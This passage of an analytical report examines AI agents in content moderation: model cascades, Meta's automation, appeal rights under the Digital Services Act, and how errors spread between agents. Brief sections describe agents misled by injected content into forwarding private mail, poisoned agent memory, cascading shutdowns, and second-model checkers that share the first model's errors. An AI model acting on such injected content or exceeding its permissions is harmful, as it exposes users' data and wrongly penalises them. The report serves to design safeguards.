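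Copying doubled the number of images with a positive label, so the thousandfold saving came mostly from choosing which images to review. The system labelled about twice as many images as a model without language abilities, with higher precision, and helped cut the number of times users saw image ads that broke this policy by more than 15%. Google has since tried other ways to limit the use of large models. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, which looks for violations by measuring how closely an image matches a written description.

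### Using both kinds of cascade

The two designs are compatible, and a large platform would probably need both. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how companies and researchers use language models against abuse, and finds both patterns at different stages. In detection, large models tend to handle the unclear cases that smaller models can't settle. In review, large models summarise long evidence and draft explanations for people.

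Suppose a platform receives 2 million comments a day. A small classifier clears 98% of them, and a larger model clears half of the remaining 40,000. That leaves 20,000 cases. The production agent decides the clear-cut ones, and the other two agents help people decide the rest.

The designs differ most in who decides hard cases. TikTok's router passes difficult videos to its strongest model, whose score can lead to automatic enforcement. ROOST's production agent is meant to act on easy cases and pass hard ones on. A team that combines the two has to choose which decisions the larger model can make. For example, the team could let it clear harmless comments but not hide suspicious ones.

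An investigation agent can also find some of what the filter missed, such as the 38 spam comments, each of which might look like harmless enthusiasm on its own. To do this, the agent needs access to comments the filter has cleared and a trigger to look at them, such as a user's report or a regular search for similar posts.

Models of different cost can also work together within a single role. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a system for investigating security alerts in which four expert agents run on cheap models and search through large amounts of data. A critic on a mid-priced model checks their findings, and a director on an expensive model reads only a short timeline of the most credible ones before choosing the next question. The expensive model is therefore used in every investigation but processes very little of the raw data.

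Slack's engineers adopted this arrangement after a prototype with a single 300-word prompt gave uneven results and sometimes reached premature conclusions. They found that telling the model to question its evidence worked less reliably than making this a separate task. In one investigation, an expert agent judged that a system was handling login credentials safely, but the critic found an exposed one. Slack has published no figures for how often the critic is right or how much time the system saves.

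### What Block and Notion report

Block and Notion each report on their own agents in Shen and colleagues' post, and neither company gives an error rate.

Block's agent turns a limited set of evidence, assembled by existing tools, into a structured summary for a reviewer. The aim is to produce labels, which are recorded judgements about cases, for training and testing a team's systems. Block reports faster summaries, more consistent labels and a clearer view of the evidence behind each recommendation, but it gives no numbers. The agent takes no enforcement action and makes no policy decisions, so Block's experience supports the assistant role but provides little evidence about a full cascade.

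Notion uses all three types of agent. Its investigation agents sort alerts and search logs, and Notion says that work which used to take a person an hour now takes a few minutes. Its production agents respond to spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) in narrow situations where confidence is high. Shen and colleagues define an assistant agent as one that helps a reviewer with a single open case, but Notion's assistant agents follow up on abuse cases and look for new product features that could create safety problems.

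The claim about investigation time is plausible, because software can gather records from several systems much faster than a person can. But Notion doesn't say how many investigations the figure covers or how often a person had to redo one. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes checking what the agent produced in three, the saving is much smaller than the headline figure.

Notion's security team has published more detail about a similar agent that investigates possible attacks on the company. In *Meet Scruff, Security's New AI Teammate*, Shah reports that the agent saves the team more than six hours a week and has cut the median investigation time for false alarms by 84%. At an hour per alert, six hours is six investigations a week, which helps a small on-call team but is far less than a moderation queue needs. Shah gives no equivalent figure for real attacks, where a hurried investigation would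 do the most damage.

Shah also reports 95% accuracy in classifying threats, based on a four-week comparison with outside products. He notes that many alerts are false alarms, so an agent could score well and still miss real attacks. The article promotes Notion's own software, on which the team built the agent.

### An invented calculation of reviewer hours

Neither company has published figures for a whole moderation queue, so this invented example shows how the savings might add up. After the initial filters, 20,000 cases remain, and a reviewer needs an average of four minutes for each. Help from the investigation and assistant agents reduces that average to two and a half minutes. Automatic decisions settle 60% of the cases.

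| Arrangement | Cases for people | Minutes per case | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People alone | 20,000 | 4 | 1,333 |
| Agents prepare cases, people decide all of them | 20,000 | 2.5 | 833 |
| Automatic decisions, no help for reviewers | 8,000 | 4 | 533 |
| Both | 8,000 | 2.5 | 333 |
| Both, plus 2,000 new cases from investigations | 10,000 | 2.5 | 417 |

If each person reviews for seven hours, the work would need about 190 people without agents and about 60 in the last arrangement. Better preparation alone saves 500 hours, so even a team that doesn't trust software to make enforcement decisions could gain a good deal.

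The 60% is the most important assumption, and the published cascades don't support it directly. DoorDash's 99.8% is a share of all messages, nearly all of them harmless, while two filters have already flagged these 20,000 cases as suspicious. Many of the automatic decisions would also have to close cases in which nobody broke a rule. A production agent that can only hide spam can't close those cases, so the team would need another agent or rule to do it.

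The calculation also assumes that every case takes the same time, but the cases software can settle are likely to be those people already decide fastest. Suppose the easy 60% take two minutes each and the hard 40% take seven, which keeps the average at four. Automatic decisions then save only 400 hours instead of 800. If preparation shortens the hard cases by the same proportion as before, they take just under four and a half minutes each, and the 8,000 that remain need 583 hours. If the 2,000 new cases are equally hard, they bring the total to 729 hours.

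People also have to check the automatic decisions. Rechecking one in 20 of them, at four minutes each, adds 40 hours and brings the total to 769. The team would then need about 110 reviewers, well below 190 but almost twice the 60 in the simpler calculation. Appeals, engineering work and the cost of running the models would reduce the saving further.

Grouping related comments into one case reduces review time. At four minutes each, reviewing the 38 spam comments separately would take about two and a half hours. A single case about the whole ring might take 20 minutes, even though it is harder than any one of the comments. The gain depends on how much of a platform's abuse is coordinated, and it would be small for a queue full of unrelated insults.

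Investigation agents can also use up the capacity that the other agents create. They find harm that no user has reported, and each discovery becomes another case for a person to review. On the more cautious figures, reviewing about 9,700 new cases a day would take as many hours as the whole system had saved. A team would have to limit how many cases these agents open, or rank the cases by severity so that reviewers see the most serious first.

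## The case for automating most decisions and the case for keeping people in charge

The three-agent design lets software handle one narrow kind of enforcement and leaves the hard decisions to people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is going much further by replacing human reviewers with language models wherever the models do better in its tests. Critics inside and outside the company object that, however well the models score, people who lose a post or an account deserve an explanation and a person who will hear their side.

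### Why the better decision-maker should decide

Human reviewers make mistakes and get tired, and two reviewers applying the same policy can reach opposite verdicts on the same post. Users whose harmless posts are removed gain little from knowing that a person removed them. If an automated system makes fewer errors than human reviewers, a platform that keeps the reviewers in place is choosing to wrong more users, or to leave more victims unprotected, so that a person can make the decision.

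Slow decisions also cause harm. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, considered an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Its owner twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and the journalist had to complain through employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It found the threats and banned the account only after her second complaint. A system that checked every post within seconds might have caught both threats before many followers saw them.

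The same reasoning counts against the bounded design, whose production agent has to pass ambiguous cases to people. Suppose reviewers would get 200 of 1,000 ambiguous cases wrong and a model would get 174 wrong. Escalating all 1,000 would then add 26 errors, take longer and cost more. Escalation improves accuracy only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive.

According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, automation can also protect reviewers by reducing how much of the most disturbing material they see, and it can improve moderation in languages with little training data.

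PwC, a consultancy that sells help with such projects, describes the business case for "evaluator agents", which are language models that judge content against a policy and choose when to escalate. It expects the cost of each additional case to approach zero and policy changes to take effect the same day, whereas retraining reviewers takes weeks. Both claims are predictions rather than measured results. Even PwC would start with high-volume work under clear rules, and it warns that full automation may be premature where decisions depend on context or changing social norms.

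### Meta's rule for handing decisions to models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, each only once it consistently outperformed current methods. Meta also said it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. People would still evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

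Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets a stricter condition, which is that a system must beat Meta's existing systems in all of the company's tests before it takes the lead in enforcement. Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and keeps tracking accuracy once the system is in use.

This rule is sensible in principle because it gives a model authority only when evidence supports doing so. But unlike the bounded design's permission limits, it protects users only if Meta has measured the model's accuracy correctly.

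Meta's early results were promising but uneven as evidence:

| Early result reported by Meta | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| More than twice as much adult sexual solicitation found as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | How many cases Meta tested, and how it defined a mistake |
| 5,000 scam attempts a day stopped that no review team had caught | How many harmless messages the system blocked |
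| User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | How many genuine accounts the system restricted |
| Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | How many legitimate advertisements the system removed |

The result on sexual solicitation is the most useful because it covers both missed violations and actions wrongly taken against people who broke no rule. The other three results show only that less harm reached users.

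Meta has since made a broader claim. In May 2025, the public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted the company as saying that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas". By November 2026, Meta was saying that its new systems, on average, make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations, according to a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

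Meta has also moved faster than "the next few years" might suggest. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta's goal was 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but says models replaced people for about half of requests in 2025. If so, much of the change came before Meta published its rule.

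The half refers to requests for review, so it isn't a share of all moderation decisions, many of which software already made alone.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Suppose human reviewers take 900 correct enforcement actions and 100 wrong ones, and miss 300 violations. A system that made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations would take 990 correct actions and 87 wrong ones, and miss 210 violations. Precision would be about 92% instead of 90%, and recall 82.5% instead of 75%. Moving a threshold wouldn't normally improve both, so if Meta's figures are right, the models are better at the task, at least on average.

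Nobody outside Meta can check the figures. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody has independently verified the results. The claim also omits the reviewers' own error rate, so a 13% reduction could mean a drop from 2% to 1.74% or from 20% to 17.4%. A system with a 17.4% error rate would still be a poor one.

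A model can also make fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average but more for some users. Suppose reviewers are equally accurate in every language. If a model made 30% fewer mistakes than they did in the languages that account for four-fifths of cases, and 55% more in the other languages, it would still make 13% fewer overall. Meta's condition that a system must perform better in all tests would reveal this only if Meta tested those other languages separately.

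Somebody also has to decide which verdicts in a test were correct. If Meta treats its most experienced reviewers' answers as correct, a model can beat ordinary reviewers but never score higher than the experts, and the test won't detect mistakes that the experts share. According to The Decoder, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Such a model could still outperform a typical reviewer, because one reviewer's careless errors have little influence among millions of examples. But it would probably also learn any misreading of the policy that many reviewers shared.

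A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer wrongful actions, because a platform may review more content when review is cheaper. Reviewing about 15% more cases would cancel out a 13% reduction in the error rate.

Smaller platforms would struggle to measure a difference of this size. PwC suggests a pilot in which an agent reviews more than 1,000 cases alongside people. Suppose reviewers made 100 mistakes in one sample of 1,000 and the agent made 87 in another. The difference is 13 mistakes, but its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is also about 13. The result would therefore be weak evidence that the agent was better. A team would need nearly 8,000 cases in each sample for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Fewer might be enough if people and the agent reviewed the same cases.

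### Meta's published precision

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide enforcement precision for the first time, at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, which means that up to about one removal in ten was wrong.

In the same report, Meta put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. The larger percentage is more useful to someone who has lost a post, because it gives the chance that the removal was a mistake.

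These figures cover content removals in general and exclude account bans. They don't separate decisions made by people, older classifiers and language models. They give a starting point for judging Meta's programme, but they can't show whether the new models are better than the reviewers they replace.

The report also shows how much such measurements depend on the people who label the samples. Meta said that adult nudity and violent content had become more prevalent on both platforms, and attributed this largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that affected how they labelled the samples. Such changes could also affect a comparison between reviewers and models. A platform that replaced most of its reviewers would still need skilled people to label test cases, but fewer of its staff would have recent experience of the work.

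### Why accuracy is not enough

The case for human control can hold even if models are more accurate than people. Suppose a model wrongly bans 87 people where reviewers would have wrongly banned 100. That is 13 fewer mistakes, but 87 people have still lost their accounts. They need to know why they were banned and to reach someone who can change the decision. They also need a way to add facts the system didn't have, such as that a stranger had taken over the account or that the threatening words were a quotation in a news report.

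The Oversight Board addressed this problem in June 2026, in its first ruling on a permanent account ban. It agreed that Meta was right to ban the account that threatened the journalist, but it had serious concerns about how Meta bans people in general. Many of the more than 750 eligible public comments it received came from people who said they had lost accounts without an explanation they understood, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. The Board calls much of this anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments don't show how often Meta is wrong.

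The Board's main objection to automated appeals, which doesn't depend on that number, is that an appeal is not effective if the company reruns the decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. A second run may confirm that the system behaves consistently, but it can't reveal a fact that was missing the first time. The Board therefore wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritise human review of borderline cases. It thinks this matters most where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

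Some of the problems the Board found would remain with any reviewer, human or automated. Meta tells users on one page that they may face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and on another that the threshold is ten. Staff who decide on immediate bans have broad factors to consider, such as "user behavior and recent activity", but no clear framework. Instagram also has no temporary suspensions. The owner of the banned account had lost the ability to broadcast live on ten occasions, and the next available penalty was permanent loss of the account. A model could apply these rules faster and more consistently, but it would not make the rules clearer or match the penalties better to the offence.

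In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell writes that users who can see no reason for a ban are desperate to find a human who will listen. He wants platforms to tell them whether and how AI was involved. He also credits Meta with doing more than most companies about these problems, including launching an AI assistant that explains removals and how to appeal. In its ruling, the Board adds that the assistant's answers must match the actual policies.

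The Board doesn't oppose automation and considers Meta's newer models promising, but the models still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It wants independent oversight during the change, and it wants Meta to publish the results of its assessments. The Board made no formal recommendations to Meta in this pilot case, so its principles on account bans are guidance for the whole industry.

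A human check before every removal would not solve all the problems that the Board has identified, either. In October 2026, it reported "recurrent enforcement failures" around elections in the United States and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Meta had suppressed legitimate political speech and left up material that undermined the elections. A person who approves removals can prevent the suppression of legitimate speech, but never sees a harmful post that hasn't been flagged.

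### What Meta's staff and outside researchers report

In November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from anonymous Meta employees. Harrison Dupré reports that they claim some moderation teams have only half their former staff and that the models often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta says its systems work in the languages of 98% of people online and can adapt to local slang. Both claims could be true, since a system may cover a language without moderating it well. Error rates for each language would help settle the matter, but Meta's announcements don't include them.

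According to Infobae, the employees also said that each failure reaches more users because the models act much faster than people. They said it had become harder to find anyone who could reverse a decision, even for someone with contacts at Meta. The threatened journalist had needed such contacts to get any action.

Staff had raised similar concerns earlier in the year. According to The Decoder, one insider quoted by the Financial Times said that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Harrison Dupré also cites an August 2026 Reuters investigation into Meta's plan to replace staff with AI as a source for the cuts to human moderation jobs.

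These employees know the systems better than outsiders do, but people whose jobs are at risk have a reason to distrust their replacements. Meta has a financial incentive too, since the Financial Times expected the change to save it billions of dollars a year, though the company says its purpose is better quality. The employees' accounts are a good reason to ask for Meta's test data, but they aren't enough to establish how common the failures are.

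Meta stressed in its reply to the Guardian that users can appeal, but one small dataset suggests that many who do get no answer. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026. Across all the platforms it monitors, it could document a response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it didn't know whether a person had written those responses. Infobae cautions that the data include only incidents that one organisation managed to document, and don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it.

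An October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined preparations for elections. Wallace quotes its finding that platforms increasingly rely on "crowdsourced and automated systems" but disclose little about how these systems work or how the platforms test them. The institute called it "an untested proposition" to use them as the main form of oversight during a fast-moving election. It was criticising the evidence for the systems, not reporting that they fail. The criticism also applies to systems in which users check one another's posts, not only to AI.

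Meta has accepted the need for quick human review in at least one setting. Wallace reports that, in a filing to Brazil's electoral court, the company listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Staffing such reviews for two campaigns is easy, but offering anything similar to millions of ordinary users is difficult.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

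European Union law gives users the right to reasons and to an appeal. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to send a statement of reasons when they act because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. This duty covers removals, reduced visibility, loss of payments, and the suspension or closure of an account, so a platform can't avoid it by quietly showing a post to fewer people.

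Besides the facts and the grounds, the statement must disclose whether software detected the content or took part in the decision. Article 17 requires the reasons to be easy to understand and as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively. A language model can write a fluent explanation very cheaply, but the explanation meets this standard only if it gives the facts that actually led to the decision. A production agent that records its evidence at each step would make those facts easier to provide.

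A company doesn't have to give a user a statement of reasons if it has no electronic contact details for them or if it removed deceptive, high-volume commercial content. The second exception would probably cover a ring of fake accounts advertising a trading site, but a real customer whose praise the platform mistook for the ring's advertising should still receive reasons.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain through a free electronic system. People who reported content can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds for changing the decision, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, but not from Article 17.

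Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A model may therefore hide a post or close an account on its own, but it may not reject the user's complaint on its own. An appeal that only runs the same software again, which the Oversight Board criticises, would break this rule.

Article 20(6) leaves open how much the staff have to do. It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't list what the person must read. On a strict reading, a qualified person must consider every complaint and make the decision, but a looser reading allows a person to approve an answer drafted by a model, perhaps after a few seconds. A platform could therefore keep a person in the process and still give users very little human judgement.

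The strict reading would limit how much labour automation can save. Suppose models make a million enforcement decisions a day and users complain about 2% of them. At four minutes each, those 20,000 complaints would occupy about 190 reviewers, as many as the hypothetical queue of 20,000 cases needed without any agents. More people would be needed to test the models and handle hard cases. Better first decisions and better explanations would reduce the number of complaints, but making appeals easier would probably increase it.

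### Four factual questions that divide the three views

Some of this disagreement is about values. Someone may believe that nobody should lose an account unless a person hears their case, whatever that costs, and would still believe it however few errors the AI made. The choice between wide automation, bounded agents and human control also depends on four factual questions.

One question is whether errors spread. Meta's comparison of average error rates is a reasonable test only if a model's mistakes are scattered, as mistakes by many separate reviewers tend to be. If the mistakes repeat or pass from one agent to another, the average understates the danger, and the case for the bounded design depends on evidence that limited permissions stop mistakes from repeating or spreading.

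The production agent and PwC's evaluator agents both select which cases to escalate, which works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Human control is worth its cost only if reviewers notice and correct a fair number of an agent's mistakes. If reviewers mostly approve whatever an agent suggests, the platform pays for their time and users get the agent's decision anyway. The bounded design has the same weakness, because its reviewers rely on case files and summaries that agents write.

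Finally, the choice depends on how quickly mistakes are reversed. Fast automated decisions are much easier to defend if a user can get a wrongly closed account back within hours. If that takes months or never happens, even a low error rate may be too high for bans, and a platform would have better reason to have a person review them before they take effect rather than afterward.

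## Whether limited permissions stop errors from spreading

An agent without enforcement tools can harm a user only if a person or another system acts on its mistake, and the containment argument starts from this premise. But in ROOST's design, people and other systems routinely act on such an agent's output. Reviewers decide cases from its files, and its work can also become detection rules, labels for other systems and new entries in the harm taxonomy.

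### What permissions prevent

An investigation agent with no ban tool can't ban anyone, even if its conclusions are wrong, and a production agent that can only hide comments can't suspend the users who posted them.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three causes of the problem these limits address: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In its example, an assistant that summarises a person's email only needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them. If misled, the assistant could forward private mail to a stranger. The developer can guard against this by choosing a plugin that can't send, giving the plugin read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" every time. The equivalents for an investigation agent are leaving out the ban tool, using a database login that can't change an account's status, and requiring a person to approve any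 ban.

OWASP also recommends that the system receiving a request decide whether to allow it, instead of leaving that decision to the language model. A platform's server would then refuse a ban request from the investigation agent even if an engineer had accidentally given the agent the ban tool.

Some evidence suggests that these are the right limits to start with. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the latest edition of OWASP's list, which OWASP (2026) says draws on thousands of real incidents.

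However, OWASP treats too little scrutiny of a model's output as a separate risk, and taking away tools doesn't address it. OWASP's list for agents also includes cascading failures, which are closer to the problem of spreading errors. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes these as a single fault that spreads across linked agents and does more harm through a chain of automatic actions. In his example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert as authoritative and shut systems down, which can happen even if the detection agent has no permission to shut anything down itself.

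Cascading failures are a plausible danger, but *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names no real incident of one, though it does name real incidents for six of its ten categories.

Shen and colleagues expect clear directions and constraints to prevent cascading errors. These should make the first mistake less likely, but they don't limit how far a mistake spreads once the agent has made it.

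### A misleading case file

Suppose 26 pupils at one school open new accounts to promote a charity sale. The accounts share three devices and post nearly the same advertisement. Their profiles name the school, but the investigation agent's playbook doesn't include reading profiles. The agent correctly records the new accounts, shared devices and similar posts, and recommends treating the accounts as a spam ring. A reviewer who relies on this file may well ban all 26 pupils, because people don't always notice when information is missing.

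The assistant agent is unlikely to help. It can read only the case in front of the reviewer, so it can't look up the profiles and would write a fluent summary of an incomplete file. Least privilege weakens the check here. A team could let the assistant agent read every account that a case links to, but this would expose more personal data to another agent.

A case file can also make harmful content look harmless. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meguellati that found that language models often soften or leave out toxic wording when they explain why a text is harmful. That study was about training data, but an agent writing a case file could similarly reduce a specific threat to "hostile language", and the reviewer might leave the threat up. Spammers and abusers may also write content meant to influence the agent that reads it.

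If the reviewer closes the case but leaves the record that links the 26 accounts, the error may persist, and the record could count against the pupils in the next investigation. Sotiropoulos describes a similar problem in which attackers plant false information in an agent's memory and the agent trusts it in later tasks. False information stored by mistake could do the same damage.

### A detection rule the agent drafts

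Shen and colleagues expect an investigation agent to write detection rules for Osprey, where each rule can be "tested, validated, and version controlled". A mistaken rule can do more damage than a mistaken case file because it applies to every later event, and the platform may act on a match without anyone opening a case. An agent that could put its own rules live would in effect have enforcement power, so someone else has to approve them.

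An agent that had investigated the 26 accounts might draft a rule like this one, written here in plain words instead of Osprey's own language:

```
if    the account is less than 7 days old
and   it shares a device with 3 or more other accounts
and   the comment is at least 0.9 similar to a known spam comment
then  hide the comment
```

Shen and colleagues don't define their three safeguards. In ordinary engineering, testing checks that a rule does what its author intended. It should catch technical faults, such as the engine reading a missing account age as zero and treating an old account as new. Validation checks whether that intention was right, so it has to catch the school case. It also has to catch rules that work now but will fail when circumstances change, for example when thousands of people copy the same sentence after a disaster.

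Version control records every change and lets the team go back to an earlier rule, but it doesn't bring back comments that a faulty rule has hidden.

Rare mistakes are especially hard to find before launch. At Bluesky's 45 million events a day, a rule that wrongly matched one event in 100,000 would make 450 mistakes daily. If the team tested the rule on 10,000 past events, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. A test on a million events would produce about ten mistakes, but somebody would still have to recognise them.

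A rule is hard to test if the agent that drafted it also labelled the test cases. An agent that had labelled the pupils' comments as spam would count each of them as a success for the rule. Running a rule on past events, or on live ones without acting, is therefore only as reliable as the judgement about which matches were correct. Someone who hasn't relied on the agent's case file should make that judgement.

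### A label that trains or calibrates another system

Block's agent prepares summaries that reviewers use to produce labels, while other teams let language models write the labels. Labels affect users indirectly, once teams use them to train a classifier or set a threshold.

Training classifiers on labels from language models can work well. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Horych in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained only on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on human labels, and better than the language models that produced the labels. One likely reason is that scattered mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset.

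Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. In work by Zhang (2025), cited in the same survey, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML tended to label too little content as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and with different instructions. These models are old, and newer ones may be less biased, but a classifier trained on such labels would learn the bias along with the task. Copying labels to near-identical items, as Google did with image advertisements, spreads the bias further.

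Wrong labels can also hide the mistakes of a system already in use. Suppose a production agent hides 1,000 comments and 100 of them are harmless, so its true precision is 90%. The team checks these actions against labels from another agent, which also mistakes 60 of the 100 harmless comments for harmful ones but labels the rest correctly. The team would then measure a precision of 96% and might decide it could safely lower the threshold for hiding comments.

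The recalibration that Shen and colleagues propose would help with the 60 comments only if the human expert judged them without seeing the mistaken labels.

### A change to the harm taxonomy

When a case matches no listed harm, the policy team may add a new category for it. Suppose 200 accounts belong to members of a traders' association who support one another's shops, and all of them like and recommend the same 15 small businesses. The investigation agent wrongly reports the accounts as a network selling fake popularity, and the team adds "coordinated promotion" to the taxonomy.

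Errors spread slowly by this route, and people have several chances to stop them, but they spread the most widely because reviewers and auditors use the same taxonomy as the agents. An auditor who checks whether the production agent applied the policy correctly will find that it did. The traders can appeal, but the reviewer will use the same taxonomy. To catch the error, someone would have to question the category itself, which isn't part of a routine check of individual decisions.

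### Why a second model is a weak check

Having a second language model check the first one's output catches many errors if the two models go wrong on different cases, but far fewer if their mistakes overlap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on three sets of answers. The two largest came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both had answered wrongly.

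On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

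Using a second model from another company helped only a little, because models from the same company matched just 2 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a team that picks the two best models may end up with a pair that makes many of the same mistakes.

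The third set is closer to moderation because it required judgement. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones for a quarter of the 1,800 pairs. Models from different companies differed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd one makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

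When one model marked the others' answers, it scored models weaker than itself too high, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. A model that audits a production agent could easily make the same mistake.

### What later studies found

Research from 2026 mostly supports these results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51, or 5.1% of the total. About half of the mistaken verdicts on those 51 items claimed a contradiction that wasn't there, so the models were often wrong in the same direction as well as on the same items.

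The title comes from a formula for the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, it is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it.

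People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research with other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that two models can replace two human reviewers.

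None of these studies tested moderation agents, and most used questions with an answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found shared, confident errors in a small sample of 46 questions, but notes that some of these errors may reflect flaws in the questions. If the key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share an error.

### How many errors pass two stages

Suppose an investigation agent and a checking agent each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). If the checking agent repeats 60% of the first agent's errors, both are wrong in 3% of cases, twelve times as many.

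The 60% in this example is an assumption. Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model repeats an error.

Error correlations allow a better estimate. If both stages have an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of cases that both get wrong is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured such correlations among models that had to choose the better of two answers. The table applies its results to 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5% at each stage. "Frontier" models are the most capable, and "open-weight" models are those anyone can download and run.

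| Relationship between the two stages | First agent's errors that the second repeats | Cases both get wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent errors | 5% | 25 |
| One frontier and one open-weight model (correlation 0.07) | 12% | 58 |
| Frontier models from different companies (0.42) | 45% | 225 |
| The assumed 60% | 60% | 300 |
| Identical errors | 100% | 500 |

On these figures, a second frontier model removes a little over half of the first one's errors. That is useful, but far less than the 95% it would remove if the two models' errors were independent. The numbers for moderation could be quite different, because the correlations come from another task and may change with the error rate.

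### Making the checks more independent

A team can still choose checks that are likely to fail in different ways. One possible method is to pair a frontier model with an open-weight model, since their errors had a low correlation, although the open-weight models were less accurate on that test. If the checking model had an error rate of 15% instead of 5%, with the same correlation of 0.07, both stages would be wrong in about 130 of the 10,000 cases, still fewer than with two frontier models. The checker would catch about 370 errors, but it would also object to about 1,370 correct findings, which someone would have to review.

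A team that uses several checking models can also give less weight to those that tend to fail together. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) tested this weighting with three models and found that it beat simple majority voting on a general-knowledge test.

Checking different evidence may help more than using a different model. A second model that reads only the case file about the 26 accounts will probably agree that they look like a ring. If it has to review the profiles or several months of activity before seeing the first agent's conclusion, it has a fair chance of finding the school. For simple facts, such as an account's age, ordinary code can check the original record without the errors a language model tends to make.

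Outside moderation, Slack's system for investigating security alerts combines several of these ideas. Each expert agent covers a different area, such as logins or source code, and has its own data. A critic agent scores the experts' findings against written criteria, and it can see their searches and the results as well as their conclusions. In one investigation, this access let the critic spot an exposed credential that an expert had overlooked. The director agent then turned the investigation to the credential and noted the expert's mistake in its report.

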